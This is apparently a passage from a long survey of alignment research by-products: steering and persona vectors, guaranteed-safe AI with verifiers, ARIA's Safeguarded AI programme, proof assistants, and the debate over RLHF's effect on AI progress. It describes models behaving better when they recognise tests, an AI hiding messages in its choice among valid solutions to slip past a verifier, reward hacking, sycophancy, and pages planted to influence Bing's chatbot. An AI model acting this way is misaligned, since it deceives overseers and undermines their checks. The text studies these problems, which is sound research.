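For six behaviours, adding the vector increased the behaviour and subtracting it reduced the behaviour, but adding the sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophancy. The sycophancy vector had a clearer effect on free-form answers. When a user proposed eating only dessert, the smaller Llama 2 model praised the idea when the vector was added and advised against it when the vector was subtracted.

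Steering could also strengthen the effect of written instructions. Telling the model to accept correction raised that score from 0.57 to 0.79, and also adding the vector raised it to 0.93. Scores on a general knowledge test changed little. Larger multipliers made the writing worse, so the researchers kept to a narrow range.

Averaging gives a cleaner direction but doesn't determine how far to move along it. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the method adds the same amount regardless of how strongly the model already shows the behaviour. If a vector raises a model's refusal score by 3, a prompt that starts at 0 ends at 3 and one that starts at 4 ends at 7. A single setting can therefore be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

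### Earlier and parallel work

Researchers were using this kind of vector arithmetic before shard theorists applied it. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". By 2016, researchers working on image generators were computing a "smile vector" by subtracting the average vector for pictures without smiles from the average for pictures with them. Panickssery and colleagues used almost the same calculation.

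Nishant Subramani and colleagues introduced steering vectors for language models in 2022. They used gradient descent to search for a vector that made GPT-2 produce a particular sentence. They could also change a text's sentiment by adding and subtracting such vectors. Each vector needed its own search. Activation addition replaced that search with a quick subtraction, which made it much easier to try new ideas.

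In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method called inference-time intervention. It acts on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The researchers used linear probes to find heads whose activations differed between true and false statements, then shifted those activations towards the average for true statements, which made the model's answers more truthful. Later that year, Andy Zou and colleagues published representation engineering, a broader set of methods for reading and changing a model's representations of concepts such as honesty and emotion.

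The link to shard theory is therefore strong for activation addition and its averaged version, but much weaker for steering in general. Turner worked on the theory, the maze project and both language-model papers. One of the maze researchers wrote that they would not have tried the project or its interventions without shard theory, though they had not carefully worked out how much credit it deserved. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study of a similar network, also credits the maze project with leading to steering in language models. But earlier work on a "truth vector" also inspired the cheese vector, and Li's group reached much the same method in a different way.

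### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automates the search for contrasting examples. A developer names and describes a trait, such as sycophancy, and software writes prompts that encourage or discourage it. The persona vector is the average activation for responses that show the trait minus the average for those that don't. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tested the method on two small open models, mainly with vectors for evil, sycophancy and making things up.

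Developers can also use a persona vector as a probe. The vector for evil became active before the model wrote an evil answer, so it could give them a warning.

The researchers then trained the models on flawed data, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems, which gave them unwanted traits. Subtracting the persona vectors afterwards reversed the changes but made the models less capable. Adding the vectors *during* training largely prevented the unwanted traits, with little or no loss on a general knowledge test. Suppose a model starts with a score of 1 on the evil direction, and ordinary training on the flawed data would change its weights enough to raise the score to 5. If the developer adds 4 to the activations throughout training, the vector already supplies the difference, so training changes the weights much less. The score then stays near 1 once the developer stops adding the vector.

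Persona vectors can also identify bad training data before anyone trains a model on it. The researchers searched a large collection of real conversations for examples that strongly activated the sycophancy vector. Models trained on those examples became more sycophantic than models trained on a random selection. Some of the examples were requests for romantic role-play, which another language model had not flagged as a problem.

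Other researchers have built on this work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a project that extracted ten vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits, one for each end of each trait, and combined them to control several traits at once. Anthropic later reported that several open models have an "Assistant Axis", a direction associated with helpful, professional characters.

### Steering in laboratories

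Steering lets developers test a model in conditions that are hard to create with a prompt. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, telling it that the situation is real may only make it more suspicious. Developers can instead suppress the activations associated with that suspicion, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misbehaviour rose, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was. But changing the activations can disrupt a model in other ways, so developers need to compare the results with those from random vectors of the same size. Turner's team had made this comparison on GPT-2-XL, where a random vector did not noticeably change what the text was about.

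Steering is therefore used in laboratory testing, but there is less evidence that it helps to train or run released products. Anthropic's persona experiments used open models, not Claude. At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried to steer Gemini towards higher benchmark scores and got a negative result. Customers usually can't steer commercial models because companies don't give them access to the activations.

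Researchers outside alignment have adopted the method for open models. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) subtracted a model's activations without an instruction from its activations with it. The resulting vectors helped models follow requirements such as a particular output format. Four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft Research. Siddique, Liam Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025) released *Dialz*, a software library for making and using steering vectors.

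### What became of shard theory

Nobody has worked out how to predict an AI's values from its training well enough to choose them. Turner moved from theory to experiments at the end of 2022, partly because he was tired of arguing about shard theory online and wanted practical results. In 2024 he still considered the theory broadly correct, but wished he had called it a "frame" instead. He also thought it suited agents better than chatbots, whose shards are harder to identify.

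One commenter on *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* thought the theory described current language models fairly well, but objected that more capable systems might settle on a single goal or start to pursue reward for its own sake, and that the theory doesn't rule out either. It would then be least reliable for the systems that alignment researchers worry about most.

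Work on shard theory continues on a small scale. *Team Shard*, a page from MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, credits the theory with helping to produce steering vectors and still invites applicants to put it into mathematical form. Adding persona vectors during training comes closest to the original aim because it affects which traits a model acquires. But developers have to name each trait in advance, and the method doesn't explain why the training data would have produced that trait.

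## Formal verification tools from the search for provable safety

Probes and steering vectors depend on finding something meaningful inside a model. Researchers who want mathematical guarantees would instead check what a model proposes before anyone acts on it, without having to explain how the model works internally. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this approach and set out its general design. The approach builds on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets an exact specification.

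Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough confidence in powerful AI. For example, OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

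### A guaranteed-safe water tank

Dalrymple and colleagues use "world model" to mean a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings, and "safety specification" to mean a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that an output meets the specification, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI controls the pump for a water tank, and the level *h* must stay between 2 and 8 metres. Each minute the AI adds enough water to raise the level by *u*, which can be anything from 0 to 1 metre, and customers use enough to lower it by *d*. The world model is

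*h*′ = *h* + *u* − *d*, where 0.2 ≤ *d* ≤ 0.6

The model doesn't try to predict demand, only to give a range that contains it. The verifier therefore considers both extremes and approves *u* only if

*h* + *u* − 0.2 ≤ 8 and *h* + *u* − 0.6 ≥ 2

At a level of 7.5 metres, the AI may add at most 0.7 metres. If it proposes 0.9, the level could reach 8.2 metres, so the verifier rejects the proposal and a simple backup controller takes over. The backup adds one metre when the level is below 5 metres and nothing otherwise. These actions always satisfy the two conditions, so a tank that starts within its limits stays there indefinitely. This holds for any pattern of demand within the range, even if the AI is a huge neural network that nobody understands.

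The algebra is simple, but the world model can be wrong. A burst pipe could drain 3 metres in a minute, or a faulty sensor could keep reporting 5 metres while the tank overflowed. Widening the model's range of demand helps, but if demand could stay at 1.5 metres a minute, the pump could not keep up and no controller would pass verification.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, the guarantee holds for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a million per minute, a figure that itself needs justification, this lower bound is 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year.

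The specification can be wrong too. It doesn't mention the pump, so the AI could switch between adding nothing and adding a full metre until the pump wore out. An engineer could add a rule against that, but it is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the user's life that the world model would have to include, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

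The paper's examples vary just as much in difficulty. One is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust, which extends what verification engineers already do. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain kinds of security flaw, and the world model covers the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another is an AI that designs geoengineering projects to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems, but nobody has a model of the climate and its ecosystems that could support a proof that a project would do this.

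### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers verified that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

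Dickson also considered a proposal to prove that DNA sequences are harmless before a machine makes them. He thought this would require simulating a virus in a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a world model can be accurate without being exact, as with the range of demand for the water tank. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, but it would be much easier than simulating a body. The reply narrows the problem but doesn't fully answer Dickson, who also mentioned sequences that someone inserts directly into a cell's DNA, which a test for cell entry would miss.

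Another worry is that an AI could hide a message in its choice among valid solutions. If it can choose from 1,024 equally good plans, its choice can carry 10 bits of information. The proposed response is to require a proof that the solution is the only valid one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the design only shifts the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit so others can inspect them. That is an advantage, but explicit assumptions can still be wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also objected that even small language models have far too many weights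 to verify. This is a weaker objection to this design, since the verifier can check an AI's output without proving anything about its weights.

The defence of Guaranteed Safe AI is more modest than the original proposal. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues presented their strategies as a way to solve the AI safety problem in general. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends these strategies for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. It also says they are unlikely to change a powerful AI's goals.

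### ARIA changes course

The largest attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple started in 2024 at the UK's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to control the risks of other AI systems.

The programme had three technical areas. The first was to create a mathematical language and software for writing world models and checking proofs. The second was to develop specialised AI to help experts build the models and find the proofs, with £18 million set aside for a single non-profit organisation. The third was to test the results on problems such as managing energy networks and planning clinical trials.

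ARIA cancelled the specialised AI area in late 2025, shortly after the deadline for applications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon gain most of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably reject all the applicants. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping at once.

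ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems such as energy networks. The original plan assumed that companies might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, so a gatekeeper could offer a safer way to use it. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that progress in AI disproved this assumption. Nora Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director by May 2026, when she wrote in the programme's second thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time.

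The £18 million went to a broader set of verification tools, and cybersecurity became the first application. The programme now aims mainly to make society harder to attack, rather than to put a gatekeeper between powerful AI and the world. The tools were originally a means of building that gatekeeper and are now the programme's main product.

### What the programme has produced

Most of what Ammann describes is still a plan. The tools are supposed to let many AI agents write models and proofs in parallel, while people concentrate on checking the specifications. A planned database would accept a new theorem only with a proof that the software has checked. Other teams are designing ways for people to find hidden assumptions, and studying who should decide which risks are acceptable.

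ARIA chose 22 teams to work on the underlying theory. They are to write a roughly dissertation-length definition of languages that can describe many kinds of system, including ones with random events or neural networks. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Part of the plan relies on certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, suppose a controller halves the error *x* in a machine's position at every step. The function *V* = *x*² is a certificate that the error dies away, because *V* falls to a quarter of its previous value each time:

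(*x*/2)² = *x*²/4

Engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove that a system is stable. People may be unable to write one by hand for a complicated system controlled by a neural network, but a second neural network might learn one. A small, trusted program would then check it, so people would not have to trust the network that found it.

The most concrete application so far is in pharmaceutical supply chains, where a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 workers. The team built a library of mathematical models of their processes and is working with companies to test AI tools based on these models. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include software on Android devices and ways to contain AI agents. Another call for projects opened in September 2026. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, its teams will work in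 eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each system they verify.

A good precedent for the cybersecurity work is HACMS, an earlier American military research programme that used verified software in real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The software withstood repeated attacks by professional testers, but people had to write the proofs, which took a great deal of labour. ARIA hopes that AI can reduce this labour enough to make verification practical for ordinary software.

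Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will use the toolkit to train models. A proof has to cover every case, so reward hacking would be harder than with a set of tests. A model could still exploit a bad specification, as with the pump. Ammann names no AI company that uses the toolkit, so it remains at the research-only level.

### Trusting a copy of oneself

A smaller by-product came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was studying how an AI could safely improve itself. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to replace itself with a faster version that follows the same rule. To approve the replacement, it needs to know that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same logic, this requires a principle of the form

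if the logic proves *φ*, then *φ* is true

A theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 rules this out. If *φ* is the false statement 0 = 1, the principle implies that the logic never proves 0 = 1, which means that the logic is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent logic of this kind can prove its own consistency.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, found a way to get much of what such an AI would need. They worked in HOL4, a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs) like Lean. HOL4 already contained a formal copy of its own logic, HOL, and a theorem that everything the copy proves is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies the copy's axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software to build one such structure in which statements keep their ordinary meaning, so any statement the copy proves is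 also true in HOL.

The method requires an extra assumption, that a certain enormous infinite set exists. The copy can't use that assumption to trust a further copy, so an AI that replaced itself repeatedly would soon be unable to trust its next replacement. Fallenstein and Kumar dealt with this by assuming an infinite series of such sets, each larger than the last.

In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein explains that the project developed software as well as theory because theory alone might mislead researchers about where the practical difficulties lie. The project did run into problems that the theory had not made obvious, mostly with how HOL handles statements that apply to many types of object. The planned next step was to build simple simulated agents that reason this way.

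The work comes directly from MIRI's programme, because a MIRI researcher co-wrote it for that purpose. But it extended a formal model of HOL that Kumar and other computer scientists had already built with ordinary academic funding, and MIRI did not invent the proof assistant. The work remained research-only.

### Compact proofs about neural networks

Researchers can also try to prove properties of a neural network itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) combined this aim with reverse engineering. They trained 151 very small networks, similar in design to language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

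The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. This quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer, because a list of 20 numbers has 64²⁰ possibilities, a figure with 37 digits.

Understanding how a network works makes shorter proofs possible. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy what they attend to. Even if the other three numbers are all one below the largest, the largest gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention. One of the shorter proofs therefore checks only lists with at most three different numbers, and uses the network's structure to cover the rest.

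| Type of proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---:|---:|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check each path through the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use an explanation of how the paths work | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks were right more than 99.9% of the time on average, so the guarantees in the last two rows are lower only because the explanations are incomplete. A proof has to allow for the worst case in every unexplained part of the network. Suppose ten unexplained parts can each change a score by up to 0.1, and the right answer leads by 0.8. In practice the changes would partly cancel and typically total about 0.3. But they could total 1.0, so the proof can't guarantee the right answer.

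Gross and colleagues call these compounding errors a key challenge for the method. The problem gets worse in networks with more parts, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection about the number of weights applies fully here. The task, finding the largest of four numbers, also had an unusually clear specification. The study is most useful as a test of interpretability, because a better explanation of the network gives a better guarantee for the same amount of computing. Nobody appears to use such proofs on commercial models.

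### The rise of proof assistants

Proof assistants have become important for reasons that have little to do with alignment. They rely on a small program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed logical rules. Readers need to trust the kernel and check that the theorem means what they think it does, but they don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. This suits AI systems, which can produce long proofs faster than people can read them.

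In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which it had published in September. Dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, completed the computer-checked version in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

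These projects depend on decades of work in logic and computer science. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) traces one line of proof assistants back to LCF, which Robin Milner and colleagues developed in the 1970s. Leonardo de Moura and colleagues first described Lean, now one of the most widely used proof assistants, in 2015. Mathematicians had used proof assistants to check a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, well before ARIA's programme began.

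AI developers had their own reasons to use proof assistants, which can check proofs automatically and so provide a reward for RLVR. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its released DeepSeek-Prover models on feedback from Lean. This use puts proof assistants at the highest adoption level, but it doesn't clearly come from work on guaranteed-safe AI.

The strongest connection is through people who expected these advances and hoped to use them for safety. Christian Szegedy, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, had suggested in 2020 that AI could learn mathematics by translating the existing literature into formal language and proving the results. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and thought this would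 make verified software much cheaper. The forecast about theorem proving has held up well. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also supports Dalrymple's decision not to pay for specialised AI, because Anthropic develops general-purpose models.

The second half is harder, because mathematics avoids the two main difficulties of the guaranteed-safe design, modelling the world and specifying what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem needs no world model, and its specification fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Software falls between mathematics and the guaranteed-safe design. One commenter on Dickson's article pointed out that a programmer can prove that a program has no memory errors, but not that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. An AI that writes proofs quickly can greatly reduce the work of verifying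 a firewall, but people still have to decide which attacks the proof must cover.

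## Would the techniques have appeared without the programmes?

If a company would have developed RLHF a year later anyway, Christiano's programme deserves credit only for the extra year of RLHF. More generally, a programme deserves credit if it made a technique arrive sooner, gave it a better form, or got it to people who used it more carefully, and the same test applies to blame.

Credit for a joint result can add up to more than 100%. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gives the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each can truthfully claim credit for all of its success, so together they claim twice what the company achieved. ChatGPT needed both a strong language model and a way to make it helpful, so the people behind either one could claim most of the result.

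### Three kinds of evidence

Earlier versions of a technique show that the idea did not depend on the programme, although an early version may have been too weak to matter. Invention by separate teams at about the same time suggests that the technique would have appeared without the programme, but only if the teams worked independently. Two teams that share staff and read the same forums provide little more evidence than one team would. A commercial incentive means that somebody had a reason to pay for the work, but this is the weakest evidence, because companies overlook profitable ideas and the profit may become obvious only after someone has shown that the technique works.

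| Technique | Earlier versions | Independent invention | Commercial incentive | Likely effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes, on small tasks | Unclear, because teams shared staff | Weak in 2017, strong by 2022 | Sooner, by a disputed amount |
| AI critics and AI feedback | Automatic scoring of narrow tasks | Unclear | Strong, because human labels are expensive | Probably somewhat sooner |
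| Training by debate | Only related theory | None clear | Weak so far | Might not exist in this form |
| Activation probes | Yes, from 2016 | Yes | Strong | Small, apart from giving staff experience |
| Sparse autoencoders | Yes, from the 1990s | Two teams in 2023, both in interpretability | Weak | Sooner, and on much larger models |
| Steering vectors | Yes, from 2013 for words | Yes, in 2023 | Weak | A simpler method, slightly sooner |
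| Formal verification tools | Yes, from the 1970s | Yes | Strong | Small so far |

The programmes deserve the most credit for some of the techniques that companies use least. Training by debate depended most on its programme, and it remains at the research-only level. Probes are used to monitor Gemini and Claude, but their development depended little on their programme. This is unsurprising, because other people have a reason to develop techniques that are commercially useful. RLHF is harder to judge, because companies adopted it widely, but it came directly from an alignment programme and it isn't obvious that anyone else was about to make it work on language models.

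### Christiano and Habryka

Christiano published his defence of RLHF in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He thought RLHF still mattered little to companies' revenue, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to become more valuable, which also made it more certain that someone would develop it. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. Since 0.3% of four years is about four days, this fits his estimate that the work will make powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner.

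Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and attributed at least half of it to RLHF. Habryka had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove a commercial bottleneck. As he remembered it, Christiano had thought this unlikely, because companies would already have been working on RLHF if it were so valuable.

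Christiano first called the $10 billion figure "totally unreasonable", but he and Habryka had different totals for AI investment in mind. Habryka put the 2023 total at $200–500 billion. He guessed that it could vary by 50% from year to year and that new products caused about half of the variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8–20% of the variation caused by products. Christiano replied that he would probably accept a 2–5% increase in total investment.

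Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because OpenAI released ChatGPT. Christiano guessed 1–4 weeks, and Habryka guessed 8–16. Habryka thought the new money would go more directly into general AI than most investment does, so each dollar would count for three to five times as much. He also saw a small chance of a much larger effect on the race between companies.

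These figures are for the release of ChatGPT, while Christiano's "few days" are for his own work, so they can't be compared directly. The effect of RLHF depends on how much of ChatGPT's success was due to it. If half was, Habryka's estimate implies 4–8 weeks for RLHF. Christiano thought that a ChatGPT trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, which would put RLHF's share close to zero.

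### The text-davinci models and Bing

Comparing two OpenAI models seemed to be a direct test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate model outputs that human reviewers rated highly. It trained the successor, text-davinci-003, through reinforcement learning with a reward model and released it a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. A commenter who had worked with OpenAI's models on most days for a year noticed a clear improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002, but a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another commenter had found 002 unimpressive in conversation but found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out.

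The two models may also have had different training data. Because 002 already depended on human ratings to select the outputs it imitated, the comparison gives a rough idea of what reinforcement learning adds to human feedback, but little evidence of how useful human feedback is. It still supports Christiano's narrower point. A company can pick out good answers and train a model to imitate them without a reward model, and this apparently brought OpenAI fairly close to the results of reinforcement learning.

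Habryka found better evidence for his side a few weeks later, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, Sydney, became hostile towards users. He thought Sydney showed what a company gets from the next-best method, and called it "economically unviable". But he was relying on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained the model badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA chatbot did not, even though neither was trained with RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to plant pages that would influence it.

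One commenter suggested that RLHF may improve a model's good answers only a little but do much more to prevent bad ones. Companies care a lot about a chatbot's worst behaviour when they decide whether to release it, so RLHF could be commercially important even if text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were about equally good on ordinary tasks. This would explain why evidence from the text-davinci models seemed to support Christiano's view while evidence from Sydney seemed to support Habryka's.

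In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, agrees with Habryka. He cites the finding that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, but he wrongly describes the larger model as having been through supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used ordinary GPT-3 for this comparison. A win over a fine-tuned model of that size would be strong evidence against Christiano's view of imitation, but their imitation-only models also beat ordinary GPT-3, so the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of imitation.

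### Which laboratories had the method

Habryka also argued that if RLHF had been about to appear anyway, other laboratories should have had it. The only one he knew of was Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind, which had used RLHF for its Sparrow chatbot in 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, who led that work, had also come from OpenAI, so Sparrow doesn't show that anyone invented the method independently.

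Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, saying he had expected Sparrow's approach to fail because it "seemed too easy". Hassabis added, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." This is good evidence for Habryka's view, because Hassabis had not seen the method's promise even though DeepMind had plenty of money and expertise in reinforcement learning. It doesn't show how long DeepMind would have taken to find it.

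Christiano's main example of someone who would have developed RLHF anyway was John Schulman, whose team, he believed, had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had convinced him that RLHF removed a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

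Judging by Ngo's account, Schulman is a poor example of an outsider. He had co-written an early paper on AI safety, and ChatGPT grew out of his team's WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. Several alignment researchers joined the WebGPT project, partly because they hoped a model that could look things up would be more honest.

A laboratory could have the method without starting a race. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a working Claude chatbot before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of speeding up competition. Having the method in safer hands would mean this kind of restraint in practice, but the benefit lasted only until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

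### After ChatGPT

Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he learned that it was the fastest-growing consumer product in history. That growth doesn't show how much of the product's success came from RLHF. Christiano attributed the success to a free, convenient chat interface and to the public's outdated idea of what language models could do. He thought people would have caught up at the latest by the release of GPT-4, less than four months after ChatGPT. On this view, ChatGPT brought the excitement forward by a few months. But OpenAI had used RLHF on GPT-4 too, so GPT-4's success can't show what would have happened without the method.

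Later techniques, such as direct preference optimization and AI feedback, suggest that companies had several ways to make a chatbot useful, but both build on RLHF, so their success is weak evidence about what companies would have found on their own. Christiano said his team had already discussed using a model's own predictions of people's preferences instead of collecting new judgements.

### Redundant or harmful?

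Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued to Christiano that his work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing AI capabilities if they wouldn't have.

Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. By the commenter's reasoning, scaling up language models would also make no difference to AI progress, because someone else would eventually have done it. He added that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This answers the dilemma, but it also means that the head start has harms as well as benefits. If Christiano brought RLHF forward by two years, researchers got two more years to study its faults, and companies may have got two more years to profit from it. A commenter on Ngo's essay called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to count only the good effects of such a head start and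 treat the bad ones as inevitable.

Christiano counted both and believed the benefits were larger, because his team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value and others would have developed it once it did. On that view, the early work did little for companies but gave researchers more time. The benefit depends on how researchers used that time, however, and Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and the splitting of questions to start working on Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models. He was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up research worked poorly at the scale of GPT-3, so researchers could have studied other things while they waited for someone else to develop RLHF.

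There is better evidence that Christiano's team did the work differently. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers far past the point where people liked the results, to measure how the reward model failed. A company that just wanted better summaries would have had less reason to do this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who often disagreed with Christiano, praised them for measuring the problem in advance and called this unprecedented at the time. When a commenter pointed this out, Ngo said it moved him a little towards seeing the research as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

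### Does obedience speed up the industry?

Habryka's objection extends to any technique that makes models more obedient. Customers pay for models that do what they ask, revenue attracts investment, and investment speeds up AI development. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* describes a "capabilities capture", in which RLHF's contribution to capabilities became more prominent than its contribution to safety.

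Samuel Marks, who now leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, largely accepts the mechanism. In a reply to Ngo, he wrote that alignment progress will almost inevitably speed up commercialisation, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. But he thinks companies still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are, and that alignment research can do enough good to outweigh the acceleration.

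Christiano expected safety research to cause only a small part of AI progress, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed things up. This argument is less convincing for OpenAI's early years, when people concerned about safety also led the effort to build larger models. Ngo reports that Amodei justified that effort partly by the need for a model strong enough to learn from human feedback and discuss human values. As Ngo understands it, Irving supported the strategy and Christiano opposed it. Christiano thinks the case that safety-motivated people did harm is stronger for their work on training language models than for RLHF. The programme may therefore have accelerated AI more by giving OpenAI a reason to build large models than by inventing a way to tune them.

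Christiano also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. That opposition might keep taxes low, but it would make existing taxes worse for everybody.

His other argument concerned an "overhang", a stock of unused potential that can later cause a sudden jump. Without RLHF, he wrote, people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly when they noticed their mistake. He would rather have the first training run for a world-changing AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because spending that is already high has less room to jump. Ngo objects that people have used such arguments to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, and that if all three speed up, little remains to slow progress later. Ngo also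 points out that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so inexpensive early progress still left room for spending to grow.

Some commenters defended a narrower version of the argument. They argued that reaching a given level of ability earlier means reaching it with fewer chips, so progress from there should be slower and leave more time to study dangerous systems. Another commenter replied that the most dangerous period now seems likely to coincide with the fastest growth in hardware, which is close to the worst timing. Marks finds most of Christiano's other arguments sound in retrospect, but calls the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked".

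A more practical objection is that companies will eventually fix the faults their customers notice, because they lose money otherwise. A safety researcher who fixes these faults early may only help the industry move faster, and could have spent the time on faults that customers don't notice, such as a model that conceals information it has. But persuading one company to work on a fault is much easier than persuading the whole industry to wait until someone has fixed it, so companies left to fix the obvious faults may not do so in time.

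## Do by-products justify paying for ambitious programmes?

A programme can deserve credit for a useful technique and still have been a poor use of money. The technique may have been a lucky result, or a cheaper project might have produced it. For anyone choosing what to fund next, whether an old grant was a good decision given what people knew at the time matters more than whether it turned out well.

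### Decisions and results

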